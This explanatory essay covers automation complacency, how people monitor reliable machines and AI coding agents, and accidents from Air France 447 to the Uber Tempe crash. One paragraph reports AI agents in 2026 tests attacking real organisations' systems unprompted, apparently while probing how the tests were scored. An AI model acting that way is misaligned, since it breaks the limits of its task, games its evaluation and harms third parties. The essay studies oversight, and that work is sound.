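The inspection model puts a number on sensible behaviour. In that model the best interval between checks grows with the square root of the time between faults. If reliability rises from 90 to 99 per cent, faults become ten times rarer and checks should become √10, or about 3.2, times rarer. If an experimenter counts only the failures that someone finds within a short fixed time, the detection rate falls by the same factor:

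D₂/D₁ = √((1 − R₂)/(1 − R₁)).

A supervisor who caught 60 per cent of failures at the lower reliability would catch about 19 per cent at the higher one, without becoming careless.

If attention drifts away from whatever never causes trouble, as Parasuraman and his colleagues thought, detection could well fall faster than this. On the design view, detection should depend mostly on how visible a failure is, so people would miss a badly displayed failure at any level of reliability. Someone who thinks better machines are worth the lost vigilance need not care how fast detection falls, provided fewer failures get past both the machine and the person. In the example, the share of cases in which a failure gets past both drops from 4 per cent to about 0.8 per cent.

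### Experiments that varied reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* mainly compared steady reliability with changing reliability. In another 1993 experiment, May and colleagues varied the level of reliability. Their participants caught more of the automation's failures when it was less reliable, as every version of the design view except the strictest would predict.

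But even the participants with unreliable automation caught fewer failures than people who monitored by hand. Reliability alone doesn't easily explain this, since someone whose machine keeps failing has every reason to watch it. Handing over the task seems to make people monitor less well in itself, perhaps because they feel less responsible, as some of Skitka's students reported.

Bagheri and Jamieson, whose sampling model supported the same conclusion about reliability, found in a second paper from 2004 that complacency was more likely when participants had a highly reliable aid and nobody had explained its behaviour. A designer or trainer can explain an aid's behaviour without making the aid less reliable, so this finding gives the design view some support.

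Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tried to study automation with a reliability closer to that of real machines. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether participants would notice a single automation failure over three sessions. Molloy and Parasuraman had used a single failure per session in 1996 to imitate a job in which failures are rare.

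Bailey and Scerbo reported that realistic levels of reliability "severely impaired" monitoring. As reliability rose, participants trusted the system more and monitored it less well. They also did worse when the monitoring was more demanding.

The link with trust is stronger here than in most of the earlier research. Bailey (2004) found in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, the dissertation behind these studies, that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation and more frequent use of it were poorer monitors overall. This may be partly because people trust a more reliable machine more and also get less practice at catching its failures, so trust and poor monitoring could rise together without one causing the other.

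Bailey and Scerbo found that monitoring of highly reliable systems continued to decline as participants spent more time with them, whereas Bagheri and Jamieson had found that monitoring became more efficient with time. Both results can be true, because Bailey and Scerbo measured what people caught, while Bagheri and Jamieson measured how well people divided their attention. Someone who gradually discovers that a machine hardly ever fails will check it less and catch fewer failures, but may also be getting closer to the rate of checking that makes best use of their time.

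Detection also depends on the type of failure and on workload. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people watch several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70, 85 and 95 per cent. The automation could fail by missing something or by raising a false alarm. Participants overlooked its misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, and they detected fewer failures when they had more work to do. Unlike a false alarm, a miss leaves the display looking normal, so there is nothing on the screen to question. A single detection rate can therefore hide a large difference between the two kinds of failure.

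Together, the experiments that varied reliability support the expectation that checking declines as reliability rises. They provide much less evidence about how steeply it declines, which is what distinguishes careless monitoring from sensible monitoring.

### How unreliable an aid can be and still help

An aid can be so unreliable that people do better without it. In a 2007 review of research on diagnostic aids, Wickens and Dixon put this threshold at roughly 70 per cent reliability.

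The 70 per cent threshold is lower than the break-even points for the icing experiment and for Skitka's students. It means that one piece of wrong advice does about 2.3 times as much harm as one piece of correct advice does good, whereas in those two experiments it did four or five times as much. The 70 per cent figure is therefore a rough average over the tasks that researchers happened to study, and an aid whose errors are especially harmful needs to be more reliable than that.

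The threshold marks the reliability at which an aid starts to be worth having, so it also has little to do with complacency. People's checking may get steadily worse as reliability rises from 70 to 99 per cent, even while the aid becomes more useful.

### The first failure

People tend to handle a machine's first failure worse than its later ones, which researchers call the *first-failure effect*. The usual explanation is that people come to expect correct performance after a run of it, and the first failure corrects that expectation. In Thackray and Touchstone's study, students with the aid were clearly slower than those without it only on the first conflict that the aid missed, which roughly fits this pattern.

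Wickens, Clegg and colleagues designed an experiment around an aid's first failure after repeated correct performance. They compared an aid that gave wrong advice with one that gave no advice when it should have, treating the first as a test of automation bias and the second as a test of complacency. They separated the two because research on alarms had found false alarms more troublesome than misses, and the same might not be true of advice. That earlier finding need not conflict with what Foroughi and colleagues found. People can notice false alarms more easily and still be more disturbed by them, since each one they notice gives them a reason to ignore the next.

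The first-failure effect makes detection rates from the laboratory hard to apply to real work. Suppose a participant misses the first of ten failures and catches the other nine. The experimenter records a detection rate of 90 per cent, but the participant already knew that the machine could fail when making those nine detections. For a pilot who will meet such a failure once in a career, the relevant result is the participant's miss on the first failure.

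A study with one failure per person avoids this problem, but each participant contributes only a yes or a no. The detection rate is then the share of people who noticed the failure, and measuring it with any precision takes many more participants.

### How much the machine takes over

A machine can also do more of the job without becoming more reliable. One air traffic system might warn that two aircraft are on course to come too close, another might recommend a new heading, and a third might send the instruction itself. All three could be right 99 per cent of the time. They differ in their *degree of automation*, or how much of the task the machine does.

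Reliability and degree of automation are easy to confuse. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, restates what she calls the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust it is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. She considers a system more automated if its automation covers more functions, runs for longer, operates at a higher level or carries out longer sequences of tasks. Greater reliability and more automation may each have this effect. But designers often increase both together, as they did between the early autopilots and the flight management computer, and then nobody can tell from accidents which one made the crew less aware.

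A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found that as the degree of automation rose, people performed better in routine conditions and worse after the automation failed. Wickens called this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

This pattern doesn't show that a higher degree of automation is a mistake. If routine performance improves by a and performance after a failure worsens by b, the change is worthwhile on average as long as

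R × a > (1 − R) × b.

At 99 per cent reliability, the loss b would have to be more than 99 times as large as the routine gain a to cancel the benefit. That could happen in some jobs, since people may be risking an aircraft to save a few minutes.

The lumberjack effect is not direct evidence about checking either. After a failure, an operator has to notice it, work out what happened and fix it, and an operator who has been left out of the task may be slow at any of these steps. One who spots the failure at once but no longer knows how to run the plant by hand will also score badly.

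Jamieson and Skraaning asked whether the pattern appears outside the laboratory. They studied qualified operators in realistic simulations of control-room work, and in 2020 reported only weak evidence for the trade-off. Their result gives control-room designers reason to doubt that more automation always means worse recovery.

Wickens and colleagues replied the same year. They welcomed the attempt to test the effect in realistic work, but objected that the studies had low statistical power and measurement problems. They also thought Jamieson and Skraaning had played down what the expert operators said about their own experience, and they questioned whether the type of automation in the studies was suitable for testing the effect. Jamieson and Skraaning answered, and the argument about types of automation was still going on in 2024.

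Low statistical power is a serious concern because control-room crews are scarce. If a higher degree of automation reduced the share of crews who dealt with a failure correctly from 80 to 60 per cent, researchers would need about 80 crews in each condition to have a four-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A much smaller study that finds no such difference leaves the question open. But low power is no reason to assume that the laboratory pattern holds among experts. Qualified operators may know their plant well enough to recover from failures that would defeat a volunteer with half an hour's training.

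### People supervising AI agents

Programmers who use AI agents now do a kind of supervisory control. An agent is a program that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, such as writing and testing software, and the programmer decides whether to accept the result. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how well people do this.

They began by interviewing 12 regular users of AI. Several said they checked less as the system proved reliable. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." But they also adjusted their checking to what was at stake, and some knew they were skipping it. One user started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. These interviews could support both the view that people check less because their attention lapses and the view that they are sensibly choosing when to check.

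In the main experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills each used an agent to complete six short tasks. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, its code failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, its code contained a hidden defect but passed the check. Dissanayake and colleagues had told all participants that code could pass the check and still be wrong.

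One hidden defect made a program for adding up a customer's bill ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and a refund of the same amount would have seen a balance equal to the charge instead of zero.

Two participants had no usable result for their last task, which left 71 attempts with hidden defects. The participants fixed 28 of these, or 39 per cent.

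| What happened | Hidden defects |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the required one | 6 |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tests for a specific problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Evidence of the defect appeared, but the participant did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants skipped further checks in only six of the 43 failures. In most of the others, they made checks that could not have exposed the defect. This complicates the attention account, in which people miss failures because they stop looking. Counting checks would have made most of these participants seem reasonably careful. In five cases, the evidence appeared but the participant did not recognise it, much as the pilots overlooked the missing guidance signal.

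People who often delegated work to agents were no better at fixing hidden defects than people who seldom did, but more skilled programmers fixed more of them. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. The trend was statistically significant, even though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. This fits Bainbridge's view that a supervisor needs the skills of the work the machine has taken over.

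Participants were poor judges of their own success. In 34 of the 43 failures they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Endsley describes a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found a similar gap between how aware people thought they were of a situation and how aware they actually were. This gap is a reason for caution about what even experts report of their own monitoring, which has some bearing on the control-room dispute. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a slightly better guide. The same person tended to give a higher rating on a task where they had caught the defect than on one where they had missed it.

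Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but found no reliable sign in either that someone was about to miss a defect. Participants did spend longer on tasks where they fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, and they spent a larger share of that time not typing. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, so the difference doesn't show that a slower reviewer would catch more.

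The experiment shows that detection can be poor even when failures are frequent, as May and colleagues had found with unreliable automation. It does not show that reliable AI makes people complacent, because the agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks. No comparison group reviewed the same code believing that a person had written it, so nobody knows how many of the defects participants would have missed anyway. The hidden defects also varied widely in difficulty, with participants fixing 75 per cent of those in the billing program and only 8 per cent of those in another task.

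Part of the experiment bears on the first-failure effect. After three tasks, participants saw their results, and many learned that they had handed over faulty code. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent, which was statistically significant. They made extra checks no more often than before, but they better understood what the checks showed. Their confidence hardly changed. Some of the improvement could be due to ordinary practice.

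In the other comparison, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that an obvious failure makes people alert and that a single success may undo this, although they call the evidence suggestive because the second figure comes from just six people.

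The drop to 9 per cent also seems too large to be explained by fading alertness. Participants who met the hidden defect before the obvious failure in the same set of three tasks fixed it about 39 per cent of the time. If alertness rises after a failure and then fades, the rate should fall back to about that level. A fall to 9 per cent would mean that a failure followed by a success leaves people much less careful than they were before, and it is hard to see why it would. Chance seems at least as likely an explanation. Across all the tasks, having already seen an obvious failure made no significant difference.

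In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go much further than these measurements. They argue from earlier research, with no experiment of their own, that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. They describe "approval fatigue", in which a user who is repeatedly asked for permission to continue stops paying close attention to the requests. The user must also follow plans, actions and results that the agent produces faster than anyone can read them.

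Some of their argument rests on observation. They cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Several participants in the Python experiment also made the second assumption. Other parts are more speculative, such as the suggestion that developers might train future agents on the reactions of inattentive users and so reinforce poor oversight. The argument about skill is plausible, but testing it would require following the same people over months of using agents.

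Some of what looks like approval fatigue may instead be a change in how users supervise an agent. With experience, a user might stop reviewing each step and watch the overall work, interrupting when it goes wrong. That user would let more steps through but also interrupt more often, so they would look complacent in a log of approvals and vigilant in a log of interruptions. Neither log shows how many of the agent's errors the user caught unless someone has independently worked out which steps were wrong.

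### What would settle it

To find out whether people check reliable machines too little, researchers would need to measure how often trained operators detect rare, real failures at several levels of reliability. The machine would have to do the same share of the work at every level, so that only reliability changed. A group doing the job without automation would show how many failures people miss even without it.

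The inspection model predicts that detection will fall by a factor of about 3.2 at each step as reliability rises from 90 to 99 to 99.9 per cent. A steeper fall would support the attention researchers, while a gentler one would suggest that people were checking more than they needed to. If detection was equally poor at every level, the display would be the more likely cause. Anyone testing the prediction would also have to measure the effort a check takes and the harm a missed failure does, because the model assumes that these stay the same at every level.

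Such a study would need about 240 operators, or about 80 at each of the three levels, if each operator met only one failure and the researchers wanted to detect a difference as large as that between 80 and 60 per cent. The operators would also need enough time with the machine to learn how reliable it was. At 99.9 per cent reliability, it would fail only about once in 1,000 cases.

A simulator could supply cases of failure, but people in a simulator expect something to go wrong. In a real workplace, failures that nobody noticed are hard to count, because doing so requires a record of the machine's actions that does not depend on its supervisor. Software may be the easiest place to start. Many companies record who approved each code change, and defects that a reviewer missed are often discovered months later, when somebody has to fix them.

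## Why unexpected behaviour remains as systems improve

Automation continues to surprise people even as it improves, and the surprises that remain tend to be ones that are hard to find by testing.

### What testing misses

Some failures happen only when several conditions occur together. Suppose a program goes wrong only when its input has six features, each of which occurs independently in one input out of 16. A tester would see each feature daily, but all six would occur together only about once in 17 million inputs (16⁶). Testers also cannot try every combination. Twenty features that are each present or absent can combine in about a million ways, and 40 in about a trillion.

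Other failures arise between parts that each work correctly. One program might send a distance in miles while another reads it as kilometres. Both pass their own tests, and the error appears only when somebody connects them.

A machine can also respond correctly to a false reading. If a heating system's thermometer is stuck at 10 degrees, the system will keep heating a warm house, and testing the system with a working thermometer would not reveal the problem.

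Systems that learn from examples have a further weakness because developers usually test them on examples similar to those used in training. A program that learned to recognise pedestrians from photographs of a sunny city might do almost perfectly on more photographs of that city and then fail in snow. Nobody wrote a rule for the program to apply in snow, so an engineer can't check what it would do by reading the rule, as they could with ordinary software.

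Testers also assume that any failure will stay inside the test. In 2026, several AI agents acted outside their tests. OpenAI found that agents in a computer-security test had probably attacked the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. METR, an independent evaluator, reported that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported further incidents in September.

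### How much a clean record proves

A long run without failures proves less than most people would guess. The earlier figure of 17 million flights comes from the *rule of three*, which takes only a few lines to derive.

Suppose a machine fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of N trials without a failure is

(1 − p)^N.

To be 95 per cent confident that p is below some value, one looks for the value at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

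(1 − p)^N = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/N.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

About one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars' death rate is no worse, a developer would need about 300 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take almost 14 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 474 million miles.

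A car twice as safe as the average driver would fail this test nearly four times out of five. Over 300 million miles there would be 1.5 deaths on average, and the chance of having none would be only about 22 per cent.

Aviation's targets are even harder to verify by testing. Regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by flying would take three billion hours, or more than 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. Engineers therefore have to calculate most of the risk from what they know about the parts, the backups and the crew. In each of the following cases, some assumption about these turned out to be wrong.

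### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigator BEA, reconstructs what followed.

Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but the computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust switched off. The flight controls also changed to a setting that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. The co-pilot who took over pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone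 on board died.

The industry knew that these probes could ice up. It expected pilots to keep the aircraft steady, diagnose the problem quickly and follow a procedure for setting the nose angle and thrust. Earlier crews had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure, but their aircraft had not strayed far from the planned path, so the airline, Airbus and the authorities thought the risk was under control. Neither co-pilot had been trained at high altitude in this procedure or in flying by hand.

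It makes sense for an autopilot to switch off when it has no reliable airspeed reading. But the crew got no clear message that the computers had found the speeds inconsistent, and the stall warning then misled them. The computers rejected the measured angle of the airflow whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, and without a valid angle the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he seems to have responded by pulling the nose back up, which stopped the warning.

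Closer monitoring before the disconnection would probably have made little difference, since the problem appeared suddenly. But someone who watched the nose angle and altitude from the moment of disconnection might have stopped the climb before the stall and saved the aircraft. The other co-pilot did notice the climb and told his colleague several times to descend, but BEA judged that he noticed late and that his colleague corrected too little.

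It is less clear that watching would have helped once the aircraft had stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. BEA suggested several reasons, including that they had little experience of stalls, that earlier brief warnings might have seemed false, and that they might have thought they were flying too fast. Bainbridge's argument about taking over fits this accident well, because the crew had to take over from the automation when the aircraft was hard to fly by hand and they knew least about what it was doing.

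### The Boeing 737 MAX

Air France 447's computers compared several speed readings, so they could at least detect that something was wrong. An automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX used one sensor at a time and did not compare its reading with another sensor's.

The MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. Boeing added the function, called MCAS, to compensate. If a sensor on the side of the fuselage indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

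On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain brought it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, according to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's accident investigators. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 another false reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed and killed all 157 people on board.

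Boeing had assumed that if MCAS activated wrongly, pilots would recognise within seconds that the tail was moving by itself and would switch off the motor that moved it. Pilots had trained for this fault. Boeing therefore rated an unwanted activation as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and let the function depend on a single sensor. It also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

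The NTSB examined this assumption in 2019 and found that Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' reactions had not reproduced the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. In both accidents, the false angle reading also triggered a stall warning and made the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree.

The airspeed failure on Air France 447 was also rated "major", and BEA concluded that the crew had not responded in the way the rating was based on. The safety calculations for both aircraft relied on pilots to step in when the system failed. If pilots handle a fault correctly nine times out of ten but the designers assume they always will, the calculation leaves out one accident for every ten faults.

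Inattention doesn't explain these crashes well, because both crews knew they were in trouble and struggled for minutes to control the aircraft. The crews' actions still mattered, though. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew with an extra pilot in the cockpit met the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the motor and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also switched it off, but at their speed they could not move the tail by hand, and they switched the power back on. The NTSB and BEA both argued that Ethiopia's final report gave too little weight to the crew's performance.

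Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and acts only once for each high reading. That change would have helped crews equally whether or not they were paying attention.

### The UK flight-planning failure

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, software that processes flight plans stopped working at NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over the UK. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK's aviation regulator, asked an independent panel to investigate and published the panel's findings as the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

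An airline's flight plan lists points along the route. A European system adds more points and sends the result to NATS, whose software works out which part of the route crosses UK airspace. That morning it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris:

1. The software found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace.
2. It looked for the point where the aircraft would leave, and accepted only points that were also in the airline's original plan. The first two candidates were not.
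3. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
4. The software accepted the match, which gave it a route that left UK airspace long before entering it.

The software shut itself down so that it wouldn't send bad data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan, made the same mistake and shut down as well. All this took about 20 seconds.

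Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the roughly 800 the system handled in a busy period. NATS restricted flights to keep the work manageable, and found no safety incidents caused by the failure. But the disruption affected more than 700,000 people, and the panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

The software had processed more than 15 million flight plans in almost five years without this happening. By the rule of three, that record was still consistent with a failure rate of up to about one in five million plans, which would mean a shutdown every 20 months at the average pace of those years.

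NATS and the panel disagreed about how foreseeable the failure was. NATS listed six conditions that all had to be present, called the combination extremely difficult to predict, and pointed out that nobody could test every scenario. The panel noted that more than 3,000 points around the world share a code with another point, and that the industry knew this well. NATS's design document had covered duplicates, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, left that logic out of the code. The panel would have expected testing to reveal the omission.

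The panel's argument is stronger. NATS is right that testing with millions of ordinary flight plans would probably have missed the problem. But a tester who had read the design document could have invented a plan to check the rule about duplicates, without predicting that a flight from Los Angeles would one day depend on it.

The backup had its own power supply and room, but it failed because it ran the same software as the main system. If two computers each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. If even 1 per cent of failures affect both computers, they will fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. NATS told the panel that developing and checking different software for the backup would be expensive, and neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any air traffic organisation that did so for flight plans.

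No supervisor could have caught this failure by watching more closely, because the system worked normally until the plan arrived and then stopped within seconds. Afterwards, engineers needed to understand how two connected systems interacted. The system that delivered the plans kept the faulty one at the front of its queue, so it resent it each time they reconnected the software. Calling the manufacturer earlier would have helped more than closer monitoring, because engineers made contact more than four hours into the incident and the manufacturer estimated that it found the solution within half an hour.

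### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Cancún and Newark in smooth, clear air when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. According to the preliminary notice in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), a blog post on the NTSB investigation. The crew diverted to Tampa.

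Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls depend on, and asked airlines to take immediate action. Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025) cites industry sources who put the number of aircraft affected at about 6,000, more than half of the A320 family worldwide.

EASA (2026), the European regulator, attributes the weakness in the A320's flight controls to a software update in one of the onboard computers. The aircraft has been in service since 1988, so people had good reason to expect the controls to hold it level in calm air. EASA's emergency order banned software version L104 and required another, L103+. *AD 2026-0134* (EASA, 2026) later replaced that order, clarified which computers it covered and allowed some alternatives. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall*, a discussion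 on a system-safety mailing list, one contributor found it astonishing that the makers had got the design right, developed it further and then got it wrong.

Improving a system can add unexpected behaviour as well as remove it. The rule of three assumes that the machine stays the same throughout the N trials, so a failure-free record applies only to the version that was tested. After an update, N goes back to zero for anything the update could have affected, and engineers may be wrong about what that is. The 737 MAX, for example, was a new version of an aircraft that had been in service for decades.

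Investigators had not settled the cause by January 2026. The French notice places the event during a probable switch from one flight-control computer to another and does not mention radiation. Passengers have sued, and AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that they allege JetBlue already knew of a recurring fault during such switches. Both explanations could be true, since corrupted data in one computer might have made the other take over.

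Whatever the cause, better monitoring seems unlikely to have prevented the injuries, and fastened seat belts would probably have helped more. A pilot watching the right display would have seen the nose drop, but by the time he understood what was happening, the autopilot would have nearly finished correcting it.

### How often pilots meet surprises

Investigators study the worst events, which makes surprises look more dangerous than they usually are. De Boer and Hurts (*Automation surprise*, 2017) surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots about routine flying. On average, each pilot reported about three automation surprises a year, and the consequences were rarely serious.

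The aircraft ended up in an undesired state, such as a wrong speed or altitude, in fewer than 10 per cent of the cases that *Automation surprise* reviewed. If those cases were typical, each pilot would experience such an event less than once in three years. But the survey depends on what pilots noticed and remembered. They may have forgotten many trivial surprises, which would make the true total number of surprises higher and the share with consequences lower.

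These figures cannot be compared directly with the older surveys of Boeing pilots, which measured the share who agreed that the automation still surprised them. Pilots could have agreed whether it surprised them once a year or every week. So the surveys show that surprises were still common decades after computerised cockpits arrived, but not whether they had become more or less frequent.

A companion study, *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017), compared two models of surprise with pilots' experience. The first is based on the individual pilot's thinking. In the second, understanding is spread across people and equipment, and the crew keeps trying to make sense of what is happening. The second model fitted well. Dekker had already criticised the idea of complacency for years, so it would be useful for researchers who defend the idea to repeat the comparison.

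Incident reports might seem a better source for trends, because NASA has collected them for decades. But the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = flights × surprises per flight × share of surprises reported.

Suppose reports of automation surprise double over ten years. If there are 20 per cent more flights and pilots now report 15 per cent of surprises instead of 10 per cent, those two changes alone multiply the reports by 1.8, and surprises per flight have risen by only about 11 per cent. Pilots report to NASA voluntarily, so nobody knows what share of surprises they report, and a campaign encouraging them to report more would raise the total just as a worsening problem would. Trippe and Mauro's analysis of incident reports therefore helps identify what triggers surprises, but it can't be used to calculate how often they happen.

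The loss-of-airspeed events before Air France 447 show how much reports can leave out. BEA found that crews had described some incidents too imprecisely for anyone to learn from them, and that the importance of these incidents for safety became clear only when someone analysed the recorded flight data. Airlines could search such recordings systematically for cases in which the automation changed mode and the pilot quickly changed it back. The resulting count wouldn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, but it would still miss some surprises and include some false ones, because the recordings don't show what the pilot expected.

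## Cars and trains in cities

Driver assistance relies on a person in the driving seat to watch the road and take over when needed. A driverless vehicle has no such person, so it has to stop safely by itself when its software cannot handle a situation. Staff in a distant office can give it guidance or send someone to move it. Removing the driver prevents failures caused by a driver not watching, but it also removes the person in the car who might notice something the software failed to detect.

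Drivers on city streets usually have much less time to react than pilots do. The crew of Air France 447 had more than four minutes between the autopilot's disconnection and the impact, whereas a driver often has two or three seconds. At 30 mph, a car travels 88 feet during a two-second glance at a phone. Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators and fly with a colleague, but a car owner can start using driver assistance without any training in it. Drivers also face a greater variety of events, because streets mix cars with cyclists, children, roadworks and school buses, whereas controllers keep aircraft apart. A car's one large advantage over an aircraft in flight is that it can stop.

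### An early test of taking over

Researchers were testing whether drivers would take over from automation long before anyone could buy it. *Driver behavior in a emergency situation in the automated highway system*, by de Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues, describes a 1990s simulator study in which 20 people drove both a normal car and one on an imagined automated highway, where cars travel in close groups under computer control. At one point the automation malfunctioned, and the driver had to take over speed control to avoid getting uncomfortably close to the car in front.

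Only half of the 20 participants took over. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be between about 27 and 73 per cent. Heart-rate measurements and the participants' own ratings also showed less activation and mental effort during automated driving, which fits the idea that they had stopped supervising.

But de Waard and colleagues found that participants rated the emergency as the riskiest condition in the study. Some of those who did nothing may therefore have noticed the danger and left the machine to handle it, or not known whether the machine was still in control. The researchers recommended making the automation's status clear and giving drivers a less passive role. Critics questioned the use of a simulator, where nobody can get hurt, and de Waard's team responded in *Reply to Comments on `Driver Behavior in an Emergency Situation'* (1999).

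### The Tempe crash

The best record of a supervisor failing to take over from a self-driving car on a real street comes from Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving equipment hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An Uber employee sat in the driving seat to supervise. Cameras and computers in the car recorded what the software was doing and where the employee was looking, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence of events.

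| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
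| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; holds off braking for one second | Looking down, or about to look up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
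| 0.02 | Operator's steering disengages the system | Steers left |

The software detected the pedestrian in good time but never recognized that she was walking across the road. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Without those positions it could not calculate her speed, so it often predicted that she would stay where she was. When it kept a classification long enough to predict movement, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

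Once the software predicted a collision, two design choices kept it from braking hard. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so whenever a situation called for braking harder than 7 m/s², the system waited one second. During that second it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to act, but it did not alert her. If the permitted braking still couldn't prevent the collision, the system would not brake hard just to make it less severe.

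Braking even at the permitted limit could have made a large difference. The car was doing 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, at 1.2 seconds before impact, and about 22 metres from the pedestrian. If it had braked at a constant 7 m/s² from there, its speed at impact would have been

v = √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s,

or about 18 mph instead of 39. (The system also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so the real reduction would have been smaller unless Uber had relaxed that limit too.) The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the collision altogether, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two radars could interfere. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with that system on, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

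The operator could also have prevented the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break, and 23 times in the last three minutes.

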